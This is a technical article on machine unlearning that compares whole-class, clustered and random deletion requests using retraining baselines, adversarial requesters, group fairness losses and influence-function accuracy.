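# Forgetting a whole class versus forgetting random samples: how the distribution of deletion requests affects machine unlearning

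## What unlearning must achieve, and how deletion requests are distributed

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. Cao and Yang introduced the idea in 2015, and data-protection law has since made it more urgent. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act let people demand the erasure of their personal data, but deleting a record from a database doesn't change a model already trained on it. Developers also want to remove mislabelled, poisoned or copyrighted material. Retraining from scratch without the data always works but takes a lot of computation, so researchers look for procedures that achieve the same result with less.

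Researchers often test unlearning methods by deleting examples picked uniformly at random. In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) argue that real requests will look different and may cover one person's records, one topic, or every example of one class (all the examples that share a label, such as "truck"). There is no single answer to whether such requests are harder to honour. Deleting a whole class destroys the model's ability to recognise that class, which deleting scattered examples leaves intact. Yet on common image benchmarks, methods that use less compute than retraining often approximate its results better for a whole class than for a random sample.

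### The retrained model as the standard

The forget set F is the part of the training set D whose influence must be removed, and the retain set R is the rest. The original model is trained on all of D, while the retrained model is trained from scratch on R alone with the same algorithm and is the standard for judging every other method. Because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random, two training runs on identical data end with different weights. Comparisons between procedures therefore use the whole distribution of models that each can produce.

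A model retrained without the forget set can still classify those images correctly. In *CoUn*, Khalil, Setayesh and Li (2025) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, after removing a random 10% of the training images. The model still labelled 97.42% of the removed trucks correctly, because many other trucks remained in the training data. When they removed the entire truck class instead, the retrained model labelled none of the trucks correctly. It labelled 69.32% of them as automobiles, 13.47% as airplanes and 12.60% as ships. An unlearning method that drives accuracy on the forget set to zero therefore matches retraining when the whole class is removed, but is far from matching it when a random sample is removed.

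Exact unlearning produces models with the same distribution as retraining without the deleted data. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024) states that the only known exact solutions for neural networks involve retraining either the whole model or the parts of a composite model that were trained on the deleted data. Approximate unlearning aims only to come close to the same distribution, usually by briefly adjusting the original model. Most approximate methods offer no proof of how close they come.

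Certified unlearning does. Write U for the unlearned model and M for the retrained one, both random, and let B be any set of possible models (say, all those that label a certain photograph "truck"). The procedure achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every B,

Pr(U ∈ B) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M ∈ B) + δ, and

Pr(M ∈ B) ≤ e^ε · Pr(U ∈ B) + δ.

Under this definition, any property of the finished model is about as likely after unlearning as after retraining. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the two probabilities differ by a factor of at most 1.105. The δ term is roughly the chance that the limit on their ratio fails. Setting both ε and δ to zero gives exact unlearning. The definition's form comes from differential privacy, which guarantees that no single training example changes a model much. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) observe in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* that a differentially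 private model needs no removal step. However, such models usually lose a good deal of accuracy.

Guo and colleagues also explain why it is not enough for the unlearned weights to be close to the retrained ones. They describe a linear model with a separate weight for each training example, which is zero unless that example was used in training. Shrinking a deleted example's weight to a tiny non-zero number can bring the model arbitrarily close to the retrained one, but the non-zero weight still reveals that the example was used.

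Zhao and colleagues define the unlearning guarantee for a particular forget set, whereas *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) requires it for every subset of the training data. Under the broader definition, a clustered request has the same protection as a random one, so any difference between them must appear in how much noise or computation the guarantee requires, or in how many deletions it permits.

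### Random requests, and the ways real ones depart from them

An i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") request here means a uniform random draw from the training data. The draw is without replacement, so the picks are not quite independent, but the important property is that the forget set resembles the retain set. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of its 10 classes, so deleting a random 10% removes about 500 from each class. Deleting every truck image also removes 5,000 images, but all from one class.

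*Learn to Unlearn* (Qu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a survey with experiments on handwritten digits, contrasts "IID" and "non-IID" deletion. Usage elsewhere is looser. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) defines random-subset forgetting as the removal of any small subset that may span several classes, which would include subsets with quite uneven class mixes. In practice, researchers draw the samples at random, and *FaLW* (2026) reports that such draws consistently give a far more even mix of classes than long-tailed requests, in which a few classes dominate.

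Requests can depart from the uniform draw in several ways:

- A whole class, every example of one label. The usual name is class-wise forgetting.
- Part of a class. In the skewed deletions of Qu and colleagues, 30% of the deleted images showed the digit 4 and the rest came evenly from the other nine digits.
- A person. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, note that one user's data may be a single example or a whole set of them.
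- A data source, such as a publisher, a hospital or a country.
- A topic. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, consider the removal of entire subject domains, and warn that deleting individual items often leaves enough signal for a later model to recover the domain.
- Outliers: mislabelled, poisoned or merely unusual examples. These are non-i.i.d. without being clustered, since they may resemble one another no more than they resemble the rest.

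*The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues, 2024) calls forget data "in-distribution" when the full training set came from the test distribution, even if an adversary then chooses which examples to delete. The term can be confusing because a whole class counts as in-distribution in this sense, though it is very different from a random sample. In the paper's out-of-distribution case, only the retain set has to match the test distribution, and the forget data can be anything, including corrupted records.

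Deletion requests can cluster because people coordinate them. Cianfarani and Cohen imagine a company that trains a language model on romance novels by members of an authors' guild. Some members are worried but leave the decision to the guild, which votes, and all the members withdraw together. The forget set is then one genre from one source. In a contrasting case, participants in a medical study do not know who the others are, and each decides alone. But even people who never confer can share a motive. Bourtoule and colleagues expect requests to vary with who uses the data and for what, with local attitudes to privacy, and with reports of misuse. They also suggest that groups a model treats unfairly may be more eager to have their data deleted.

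The evidence on how people actually request deletion is indirect, because it concerns databases and search results, not trained models. *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Caro and colleagues, 2019) examined 3.2 million web addresses that Europeans had asked Google to delist, and found that 1,000 requesters generated 16% of the requests. *Almost Two Million Contact 23andMe Over Genetic Data* (Raywood) reported that about 15% of the genetic-testing company's customers asked it to delete their data after it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. This shows that one event can set off many requests at once, but not that the people who made them were alike.

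Bourtoule and colleagues had no data on deletion requests to models, so they made up a plausible scenario with three countries. One country holds 10% of the data, but its records are ten times as likely to be withdrawn as those of the largest country, which holds 77%. Under these assumptions, the smaller country would send about half of all deletion requests.

### How researchers measure the result

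The simplest measures are forget, retain and test accuracy, which are the shares of correct answers on the forget set, the retain set and fresh test data. Some papers instead report "unlearn accuracy", which is one minus forget accuracy. A membership inference attack tests privacy by trying to tell from a model's behaviour, such as its confidence, whether an example was in the training data. An unlearning method should match the scores that retraining gives for the same deletion request, whether those are high or low. On the attack score that Khalil and colleagues use, retraining gives about 11% after random forgetting and 100% after removing all trucks.

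Two summary scores measure the distance to those targets. Khalil and colleagues use the average gap,

average gap = ¼ (|RA − RA\*| + |UA − UA\*| + |TA − TA\*| + |MIA − MIA\*|),

where RA, UA and TA are retain, unlearn and test accuracy, MIA is the attack score, and the star marks the retrained model's value. Zero is best. The "tug-of-war" score of Zhao and colleagues leaves out the attack and multiplies:

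ToW = (1 − d_F) · (1 − d_R) · (1 − d_T),

where each d is the absolute difference in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models, on the forget, retain and test sets in turn. It runs from 0 to 1, and 1 is best.

Both scores rest on averages over many examples, so a model can do well on them while getting the wrong images wrong. Georgiev and colleagues work example by example. For each input x they collect the margin (roughly, how strongly a classifier prefers the correct label to the others) from many unlearned and many retrained models, and compute

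KLoM(x) = KL(retrained margins, unlearned margins),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Zero is perfect. KLoM also catches a failure that some attack-based tests miss. A model reduced to random guessing treats forgotten and never-seen examples identically, and so passes a test that only asks whether an attacker can tell them apart. It does not match the retrained model's margins.

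### Five meanings of "harder"

Papers that call one request harder than another of the same size may have any of five things in mind.

The retrained model may lose accuracy. No unlearning method can repair this loss, because unlearning aims to reproduce the retrained model. Cianfarani and Cohen isolate the loss by using retraining as the unlearning procedure and asking how much damage coordinated requesters can do. In Qu and colleagues' digit experiment, uniform deletion of up to 30% of the training set lowered test accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points. Under the skewed deletion, accuracy with DeltaGrad, a fast substitute for retraining, fell from about 87.4% to 79.2%, and accuracy also dropped badly with full retraining. At that ratio, they had deleted about 5,400 of roughly 6,000 training images of the digit 4. A benchmark can hide the loss if its test set leaves out the deleted class.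 Khalil and colleagues report 95.14% test accuracy for the model retrained without trucks, which is possible only if the test set also has no trucks, since a model that gets every truck wrong cannot exceed 90% on the full test set.

Unlearning can also be harder in a geometric sense, when the parameters must move further from the original model to reach the retrained one. An influence function gives a first-order estimate of this change from the gradients of the deleted examples, which show how each example pulls on the weights. The estimate for a group adds these pulls together, so its size depends on whether they point in the same direction.

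A proof can also become weaker, or need more noise. The method of Guo and colleagues corrects the weights in one step, which leaves a small error, and adds random noise during training to hide that error. If the bound on the error doubles, the noise must also double to keep the same ε. Theorists often study the deletion capacity instead, which is the largest number of examples a method can unlearn while test error stays under a set limit.

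Computing time also matters. Bourtoule and colleagues split the training data into shards and train a separate model on each, so a deletion requires retraining only the affected models. The amount of retraining depends on how the requested deletions are spread across the shards. Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues define a second deletion capacity, with a limit on computing time instead of error. They prove that with out-of-distribution data, a standard certified method can need more time than full retraining to unlearn a single example.

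Last, an approximate method may end further from the retrained model, and on this count the results often favour whole classes. The simplest method is fine-tuning, which just continues training on the retain set. For Khalil and colleagues it left an average gap of 0.04 percentage points after the removal of all trucks, against 0.65 for a random 10%. Zhao and colleagues trace difficulty in this sense to two properties of the forget set. Entanglement is the degree to which forget and retain examples overlap in the model's internal representation. The memorization score of an example i is

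mem(i) = Pr(correct on i | i in training) − Pr(correct on i | i left out),

which is high for oddities that a model can only get right by having seen them. More of either makes unlearning harder. A whole class tends to sit apart from the others and so has low entanglement, while a random sample is mixed in with everything that has to stay. Khalil and colleagues accordingly treat random forgetting as the more demanding test, and ran most of their experiments on it.

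## What even perfect retraining loses when a group disappears

Even a fully retrained model can lose accuracy, and how much depends on which examples are missing. Cianfarani and Cohen work out how far a retrained model's error can rise, first in theory and then in an experiment with images.

### A model in which only complete removal counts

Their theory uses a deliberately simple learning problem. The population consists of m subpopulations, and subpopulation i makes up a share p_i of it. All members of a subpopulation are identical, and a separate fair coin flip sets each subpopulation's label to 0 or 1. The training set contains a random number of examples from subpopulation i, N·p_i on average, where N is the expected size of the set.

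Because of the coin flips, the label of one subpopulation gives no clue to the label of another. The best learning algorithm therefore memorises the label of every subpopulation in the training set and guesses on the rest, where it is right half the time. Its expected error is

err = ½ Σ p_i · 1[the training set has no copy of i],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Deleting a forget set F raises the error by

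½ Σ p_i · 1[F contains every copy of i],

where the sum covers the subpopulations that had at least one copy to begin with.

Suppose the training set has ten groups of 1,000 examples, and each group is a tenth of the population. Deleting one whole group adds ½ × 0.1 = 0.05 to the error, because the model now guesses on a tenth of all cases. Deleting 999 members of the group adds nothing, because the model can still learn the group's label from the remaining example. Deleting 1,000 examples at random also adds nothing unless they all come from the same group, which has a probability of less than one in 10^1,400.

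The gap is this wide only because the groups are large. If the same 10,000 examples form 5,000 pairs, deleting 1,000 examples at random removes both members of about 50 pairs and adds 0.005 to the error, while deleting 500 complete pairs adds 0.05. If every example is unique, any 1,000 deletions add 0.05, clustered or not. Any extra error from clustered deletion in this model comes from removing the duplicates that random deletion would usually leave.

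### Requesters who try to do damage

Cianfarani and Cohen study the worst case, in which requesters can make up to k deletions and want to raise the retrained model's error as much as possible. In the subpopulation model, this is a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited capacity. Each subpopulation is an item, its value is its share of the population, its weight is its number of copies in the training set, and the bag's capacity is k.

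How well requesters can solve the puzzle depends on what they know. Collective requesters, like the authors' guild in the earlier example, can see the whole training set. Individual requesters each use their own record and the model to compute a score under a rule fixed in advance, and those with the highest scores request deletion first. Either kind can also be adaptive, watching how the model changes after each deletion before choosing the next.

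Knowing the whole training set can increase the expected damage by a factor of at least 1.5. The proof uses two groups that each make up half the population and a deletion budget of N/2, the expected size of one group. When N is large, each group has about an even chance of being too big to delete completely. Collective requesters know the actual sizes and target the smaller group, so they fail only when both are too big, which happens a quarter of the time. Individual requesters have to guess and succeed half the time. Removing a group adds 0.25 to the error, so the expected damage is ¾ × 0.25 = 3/16 for collective requesters and ½ × 0.25 = 1/8 for individual ones.

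This factor does not compare clustered requests with random ones, because the individual requesters in the proof also delete one group at a time. They do worse only because they sometimes pick the wrong group. Requesters who deleted the same number of examples at random would almost never eliminate a group, and would do practically no damage.

Adaptivity matters less here. For individual requesters, it can raise the expected damage by a factor of at least 1.064, in a case with three subpopulations that the researchers found by searching many settings. It helps because an adaptive requester learns a group's size once the group is gone and can then use the remaining budget better. For collective requesters, adaptivity adds nothing under exact retraining, because the final model depends only on which examples are missing, and someone who knows the training set can work out the best list of deletions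 beforehand. (Adaptive requests can undermine the guarantees of sharded training, but that is a separate problem.) Nobody has yet found upper limits for the factors of 1.5 and 1.064.

For a more realistic test, Cianfarani and Cohen trained an image classifier, ResNet18, on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 25,000 images. They deleted 9,000 images in batches of 1,000, retrained after each batch, and averaged over four trials. One simulated requester chose at random. Another ranked the images by Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each member contributes to a joint result. For image j in a training set D of n images it is

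φ_j = (1/n) Σ [h(S ∪ {j}) − h(S)] / C(n−1, |S|),

where the sum runs over all subsets S of D that leave out j, h(S) is the test accuracy of a model trained on S, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. Computing this for a neural network would take far too many training runs, so they computed it for a simple stand-in that classifies each image by its ten nearest neighbours in the network's last layer.

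Random deletion brought test accuracy down from roughly 88% to 83.2%, and deleting the images with the highest Shapley values first brought it down to 81.6%. But when the requester recalculated the values as the deletions proceeded, accuracy fell to 62.7%. This is consistent with the theorem that adaptivity doesn't help collective requesters, because the theorem is about the best possible requester. A fixed Shapley ranking is a rule of thumb, and recalculating it corrects some of its mistakes. In the subpopulation model, for example, the value of each copy is low as long as the others remain, even though losing all of them is harmful.

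The 62.7% accuracy is also less remarkable than it looks, because 9,000 deletions are enough to remove three of the ten classes completely. Each class has only about 2,500 images in the halved training set. A model that has never seen three classes cannot score above 70% on the full test set, and would score about 62% if it kept its 88% accuracy on the other seven. Cianfarani and Cohen do not report which classes the deleted images came from, so the experiment shows that well-chosen deletions can greatly reduce accuracy, but not that those deletions were clustered. It also covers only one dataset and one type of network, and the researchers call it a proof of concept.

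They repeated the test with SCRUB, an approximate method that trains the model to imitate the original on everything except the forget set. Accuracy rose at first and then fell only slightly or not at all, and deleting samples in the fixed Shapley order did no visible damage even after 9,000 deletions. Retraining on the same data loses several points of accuracy, so a model that keeps those points does not match the retrained one.

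### The digit 4

Qu and colleagues made an early measurement of the same loss in 2023. They trained a small network with 300 hidden units on MNIST, which has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, and averaged the results over 20 runs. Uniform deletion hardly changed accuracy, but deletion weighted towards 4s lowered accuracy with DeltaGrad from about 87.35% to 79.21%.

By then they had deleted 18,000 images, and only about 440 of the 5,842 images of 4s were left. The other digits lost 1,400 images each and kept about 4,600 on average, so the share of 4s in the training data had dropped from nearly 10% to about 1%.

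The test set still contained 982 images of 4s, or 9.8% of the total. If the original model recognised 4s as well as the average digit, misclassifying all of them would lower overall accuracy by about 8.6 percentage points. It actually fell by 8.1 points. Accuracy on 9s rose from 82.9% to 88.3%, which by itself raises overall accuracy by about half a point. A handwritten 4 looks much like a 9, so a model that has seen few 4s presumably mistakes fewer 9s for 4s. Qu and colleagues don't report accuracy on 4s, but these figures fit a model that had almost stopped recognising them.

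In the subpopulation model, 440 surviving examples would have prevented any loss. In real training, that can be too few, because a class that makes up 1% of the data has little influence on the weights. The network was also poorly trained. Small networks routinely exceed 97% accuracy on MNIST, and a better-trained one might have learned much more from 440 examples.

Qu and colleagues conclude that non-i.i.d. unlearning is challenging, but full retraining lost accuracy too, so most of the drop is not evidence of a fault in DeltaGrad. Finding such a fault would require comparing DeltaGrad with retraining at the same deletion ratio, and they give an exact figure only for DeltaGrad. The experiment is good evidence that a lopsided deletion can ruin one class, but it only weakly supports the claim that such a deletion makes unlearning less faithful.

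### Unequal losses between groups of people

A deletion request can also affect just one demographic group within a class. In *Group-robust Machine Unlearning*, De Min, Roy and colleagues (2025) define a group by a label and a personal or background attribute, such as the label "blond hair" with the attribute "male". They deleted 10%, 50% or 90% of one group's training images and retrained on the rest. The table gives their results for 90% deletion, averaged over three runs. The tasks are to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities (CelebA), to tell waterbirds from landbirds (Waterbirds), and to estimate a person's age (FairFace).

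| Group that lost 90% of its images | Group accuracy, original | Group accuracy, retrained | Group accuracy, retrained with reweighting | Overall accuracy, original and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men (CelebA) | 41.1% | 25.4% | 35.9% | 95.9%, 95.9% |
| Waterbirds on land (Waterbirds) | 55.9% | 41.7% | 43.0% | 86.5%, 84.3% |
| African Americans aged 20–29 (FairFace) | 69.0% | 37.1% | 53.9% | 56.6%, 56.0% |

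Overall accuracy hardly changes, but the model becomes much worse for the group whose data was deleted. Smaller requests do less harm. Deleting 10% of the FairFace group lowered accuracy for that group by 2.6 points, and deleting half lowered it by 12.5. The size of the remaining group also matters. In a CelebA experiment that deleted most images of both blond men and non-blonde women, accuracy for blond men fell by about 20 points as their share of the data fell from 0.8% to 0.1%. Accuracy for non-blonde women changed little, although their share fell from 44% to 7%.

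Reweighting separates two causes of the loss. De Min and colleagues retrain on exactly the same retain set, but draw the surviving members of the depleted group more often, so that the group's share of the training stream matches its original share. The weight is

α_g = (share of group g in the original data) / (share of group g in the retain set).

Any accuracy that reweighting restores is accuracy the retrained model had lost to imbalance, not to missing information. In the 90% experiments, reweighting restores about two thirds of the loss for blond men and half for the FairFace group. It recovers almost nothing for waterbirds on land. That group had only 56 training images, of which about six were left, and the network overfits when it sees the same few images repeatedly.

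De Min and colleagues judge other methods against reweighted retraining instead of plain retraining. After they deleted half of the FairFace group, the plainly retrained model labelled 57.8% of the deleted images correctly and the reweighted one 69.3%, so a method that matches one standard will miss the other by more than 11 points. Reweighting also requires group labels, and the weights preserve one fact about the deleted data, the group's share of the original data.

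Two earlier papers found weaker or mixed effects. In *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) deleted half of the data from either the privileged or the unprivileged group in three tables of personal records, covering incomes, bank customers and criminal defendants. The groups were defined by sex, race or age. After full retraining, fairness changed only weakly and accuracy changed by less than 5%. One likely reason is that they deleted people regardless of label. If half of all women are removed from the income data, the proportion of high earners among the remaining women stays about the same. De Min and colleagues, by contrast, deleted blond men and kept the other men, which teaches the model that men are even less likely to be blond. Zhang and colleagues also used a different measure, comparing how often each group received favourable predictions, so a loss of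 accuracy that affected both groups equally would not count as unfairness.

Concentrating deletions in one group does not always widen the gap in error rates between groups. In *Fair Machine Unlearning*, Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on records of defendants, incomes and high-school students. They deleted people at random, only from the racial minority, or only from the majority, then measured the gap. On the income data, deleting from the minority narrowed the gap for ordinary models. The researchers suggest that removing outliers can improve fairness, just as it can help a model generalise.

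The same experiments also revealed a weakness in models trained to be fair, whose training objective includes a penalty that compares members of the two groups who share a label. Racial minorities make up only about 10% of the income data, and once deletions had removed nearly all of them, too few people remained for the comparison and the fairness results varied widely from run to run. Oesterling and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop, in which worse service for a group leads more of its members to withdraw their data, which makes the service worse still. They did not simulate this loop, but losses like those De Min and colleagues measured could start one.

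### How the test set changes the verdict

All these losses depend on which cases the test set includes. In the ten-group example, deleting a whole group adds 0.05 to the error only because a tenth of the test cases still come from that group. If the test set left that group out, the deletion would not increase the error.

Khalil and colleagues left trucks out of their test set, so their retrained model's accuracy of 95.14% does not reflect a loss of this kind. On the full CIFAR-10 test set, where one in ten images is a truck, the model would get every truck wrong and score 0.9 × 95.14% = 85.6%.

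Leaving the forgotten class out of the test set can even turn a loss in accuracy into a gain, because the model no longer confuses other classes with it. In an extreme case, Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, used CLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions, to sort faces into young women, young men, old women and old men, then disabled the description for young women. Accuracy on young women fell from 98.8% to zero, while average accuracy on the other three groups rose from 54.5% to 78.6%. Nearly all of the gain came from old women, whom the model could no longer mislabel as young. But young women made up just over half of the 19,962 test faces, so accuracy over all the faces fell by about 44 points. Haruna and colleagues edited the classifier without removing any training data and had no retrained model for comparison,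 so their figures illustrate the effect of the test set but don't measure what retraining loses.

The loss may not be visible in overall accuracy even when the test set includes the group. Each group changes overall accuracy by its own change in accuracy multiplied by its share of the test set. Blond men make up about 0.8% of the CelebA training images. If their share of the test images is similar, their 15.7-point loss lowers overall accuracy by only 0.13 points, which is why the overall accuracy column of the table barely changes.

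The right test set depends on what inputs the model will receive after the deletion. If a company withdraws a product line and the classifier will never be given examples of it again, a test set without that class is appropriate. If trucks stay on the road, or the people who withdrew their photographs keep using the service, the test set has to include them, and accuracy for the affected group has to be reported separately.

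## How far the model must move: why similar examples add up

Most unlearning methods that use little compute start from the original model's parameters and adjust them, so it matters how far those parameters are from the retrained model's. The retrained model's accuracy does not measure this distance. The simplest case is a model whose only parameter is an average.

### Removing points from an average

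Suppose the model is a single number, the mean x̄ of n measurements. All the measurements add up to n·x̄, and the f points in the forget set add up to f·x̄_F, where x̄_F is their own mean. The points that stay therefore have the mean (n·x̄ − f·x̄_F)/(n − f), which differs from the original by

shift = f/(n − f) · |x̄_F − x̄|.

For a cluster whose mean lies a distance Δ from the overall mean, the shift is Δ·f/(n − f). The mean of a random forget set usually lies much closer, at a typical distance of σ√((n − f)/(nf)), where σ is the standard deviation of the measurements. The typical shift is then

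σ · √( f / (n(n − f)) ).

With 10,000 points, 1,000 deletions and σ = 1, a random deletion moves the mean by about 0.0033. Deleting a cluster with Δ = 2 moves it by about 0.22, 67 times as far. The gap widens as the dataset grows. With a million points and 100,000 deletions, the random shift falls to 0.00033, while the cluster still moves the mean by 0.22.

The shift is limited because the average of a tenth of the points cannot lie more than 3σ from the overall mean. A larger distance would push σ up. Removing 1,000 points therefore cannot move this mean by more than 0.33, whichever points are chosen. In general, the limit is σ√(f/(n − f)), exactly √n times the typical random shift.

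Similarity among the deleted examples is not enough to produce a large shift. A tight cluster centered on the overall mean has Δ = 0, so deleting it changes nothing.

### From an average to a trained model

When training has fully converged, the gradients of all the training examples add up to zero, apart from a small contribution from any penalty on large weights. After the forget set is deleted, the gradients of the remaining examples, the retain set, add up to minus the sum of the deleted examples' gradients. The size of that sum determines how strongly the retain set pulls the model away from its old parameters.

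The gradients of random examples point in many directions and largely cancel. If s is the typical length of one gradient, the sum over f random examples has a length of about s√f, or slightly less when f is a sizeable part of the dataset. The gradients of a cluster share a direction, so their sum grows in proportion to f. For 1,000 deletions out of 10,000, the random sum has a length of about 30s. If the mean of the cluster's gradients has a length of s/2, their sum has a length of 500s.

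A softmax classifier, the usual last layer of an image classifier, shows why members of one class pull together. It has a weight vector w_c for each class c, scores an input x by the product w_c·x, and turns the scores into probabilities p_c. The gradient of the loss with respect to w_c is

(p_c − 1)·x if c is the correct class, and p_c·x if it is not.

If the model gives a picture of a truck probabilities of 0.80 for truck, 0.15 for automobile and 0.05 for ship, the gradient is −0.20x for the truck weights, +0.15x for the automobile weights and +0.05x for the ship weights. Another truck's gradient will have different numbers but the same signs, because every probability lies between 0 and 1. Training moves weights against the gradient, so all trucks with similar features move the truck weights towards those features and the other weights away from them.

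The shared label is as important as the shared appearance. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, study how far the effects of two training examples a and b on a target, such as the test loss, line up. For a classifier with two classes, they prove that this alignment equals

(q_a − y_a)(q_b − y_b) · ⟨x_a, x_b⟩,

where q is the predicted probability of class 1, y is the true label (0 or 1), and the last factor measures how similar the inputs are. For similar inputs, the product is positive if the labels agree and negative if they differ. In experiments on three image datasets, the best-aligned pairs came from within one class, and the most opposed pairs were lookalikes from different classes. A request that covers similar pictures of cats and dogs should therefore move the model less than one that covers the same number of cats.

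Deleting a whole class, such as "truck", removes every example that raised the model's score for that class. The loss on the retain set then keeps falling however low the "truck" score goes, so no finite weights minimise it. The distance between the retrained model and the original therefore depends on the penalty on large weights, or on when training stops.

How far the model moves depends on the curvature of the loss as well as the size of the pull. A network that fits its training data almost perfectly gives nearly every correct label a probability close to 1, which makes all the gradients tiny, whether or not the examples are clustered. But the loss is almost flat there too, so even a weak pull can move the parameters a long way.

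### Influence functions and the Newton step

Two standard estimates do this in different ways. Let θ̂ be the original parameters and g_F the sum of the forget set's gradients at θ̂. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss and measures the loss's curvature. H_F is the forget set's contribution to H.

Imagine lowering the weight of the deleted examples gradually from 1 to 1 − t. At every stage the best parameters θ(t) keep the total gradient at zero:

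Σ_{all} ∇ℓ_i(θ(t)) − t · Σ_{F} ∇ℓ_i(θ(t)) = 0,

where ℓ_i is the loss on example i. Differentiating this equation at t = 0 gives H·θ′(0) = g_F, so the parameters set off in the direction H⁻¹g_F. The influence function extends that initial movement in a straight line to t = 1, where the examples have no weight left:

influence estimate = θ̂ + H⁻¹ g_F.

The one-step Newton estimate instead fits a quadratic curve to the loss on the retain set and jumps to its lowest point:

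Newton estimate = θ̂ + (H − H_F)⁻¹ g_F.

The formulas differ only in H_F, the curvature lost when the forget set is removed. The Newton step is exact for a squared loss, and some certified methods use it for their updates. The average in the earlier example minimizes a squared loss, with each point contributing a curvature of 1. The influence estimate divides the cluster's summed gradient by n and gives a shift of 0.20, while the Newton step divides it by n − f and gives the correct shift of 0.22.

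A 10% error is mild, but it can be much larger when the deleted examples supplied most of the curvature in some direction. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, work this out for repeated copies of a single training point. If each copy supplies a share h of the curvature in its own direction, then for r deleted copies

Newton estimate of the shift = influence estimate of the shift / (1 − r·h).

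Suppose 100 copies together supply 99% of the curvature, so h = 0.0099. The table gives the shift in units of the influence estimate for one copy.

| Copies deleted | Influence estimate | Newton estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 50 | 50 | 99 |
| 99 | 99 | 4,975 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 |

The first deletions hardly change the model because it is still trained on the remaining copies. The influence estimate multiplies this small initial effect by the number of deletions, so it doesn't account for the larger effect of deleting the last few copies. The subpopulation model of Cianfarani and Cohen is a more extreme case, in which only deleting the last copy has an effect.

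For a random 1% of a large dataset, H_F is about 1% of H in every well-represented direction, so the two estimates nearly agree. A cluster of the same size can account for most of the curvature in a few directions, and the estimates can then differ much more. A stronger penalty on large weights limits this gap because it adds curvature that remains after any deletion.

### How well the influence estimate works on real groups

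Koh and colleagues tried to make the influence estimate fail. They trained linear classifiers on five datasets of hospital readmissions, spam, pictures of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and sentences about chemicals and diseases. For each dataset they built about 1,700 groups of training examples, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data. Some groups were random, and some came from one class. Others contained examples that shared a feature value, were clustered by their features or gradients, or strongly influenced the same test example. They then deleted each group, retrained, and compared the real effect with the predicted one.

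The predicted and actual rankings agreed closely. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was between 0.89 and 0.99 across all datasets and three measures of the effect: a test prediction, the test loss, and the loss on the deleted examples themselves. But the estimate usually understated the size of the effect, often by a lot. The main exception was groups whose deletion lowered the test loss. The Newton step came much closer to the real effects on most of the datasets where it was tested.

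Some of this correlation is easy to achieve. The groups differ in size by a factor of 100, and bigger deletions tend to have bigger effects, so even a crude estimate would get much of the order right. Koh and colleagues reduced this problem for one kind of group by including small groups with both strong and weak average influence. They also tested naturally occurring groups, such as the examples written by each crowdworker in a dataset of sentence pairs. The correlation between the predicted and actual effect of deleting one worker's examples was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of text. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict the effect of deleting them.

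A correct ranking may be enough to choose which data to inspect. Unlearning also requires the size of the effect, because an update in the right direction that stops halfway leaves much of the forget set's influence in the model.

The ranking can also fail. Koh and colleagues constructed a dataset of 120 points in which the influence and Newton estimates for selected pairs of points were almost uncorrelated and sometimes had opposite signs. In a second construction, they deleted only copies of single points, and set each point's distance from the origin so that the divisor 1 − r·h shrank much faster for some points than for others. A deletion with a small influence estimate could then have a large Newton estimate. They designed both cases to make the influence estimate fail, and they could not explain why it did so much better on real data.

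Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) offer an explanation in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, which applies the Newton step to each deleted example separately and adds up the results. In a linear classifier, this multiplies each example's influence by 1/(1 − h_i), where h_i is the share of curvature that example i supplies in its own direction. The factor is always above 1, which accounts for the underestimates. If it is similar for most examples, it scales all the predictions by about the same amount and preserves their order. On pictures of cats and dogs, it evidently varied too much. The influence estimate's errors differed so much between ways of choosing the deleted group that it got even the order wrong, while the rescaled version remained accurate.

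Their tests included clustered groups of up to 5% of the training data, so the method does not require random deletions. But its accuracy guarantee assumes that different examples contribute curvature in mostly different directions, and near-duplicates violate this assumption. In the example with 100 copies, rescaling raises the estimate only from 100 to 101, while the Newton step gives 10,000.

Clustering can also make the Newton step inaccurate, though less often. In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) calculate how the errors grow for a two-class linear classifier with d parameters and normally distributed features. The table gives the growth rates without constants or logarithmic factors.

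| Distance between | Average over random sets of f examples | Worst set of f examples |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step and retrained model | fd / n² | (f² + fd) / n² |
| Influence estimate and Newton step | (f^1.5 d^0.5 + f^0.5 d^1.5) / n² | (f² + f^0.5 d^1.5) / n² |

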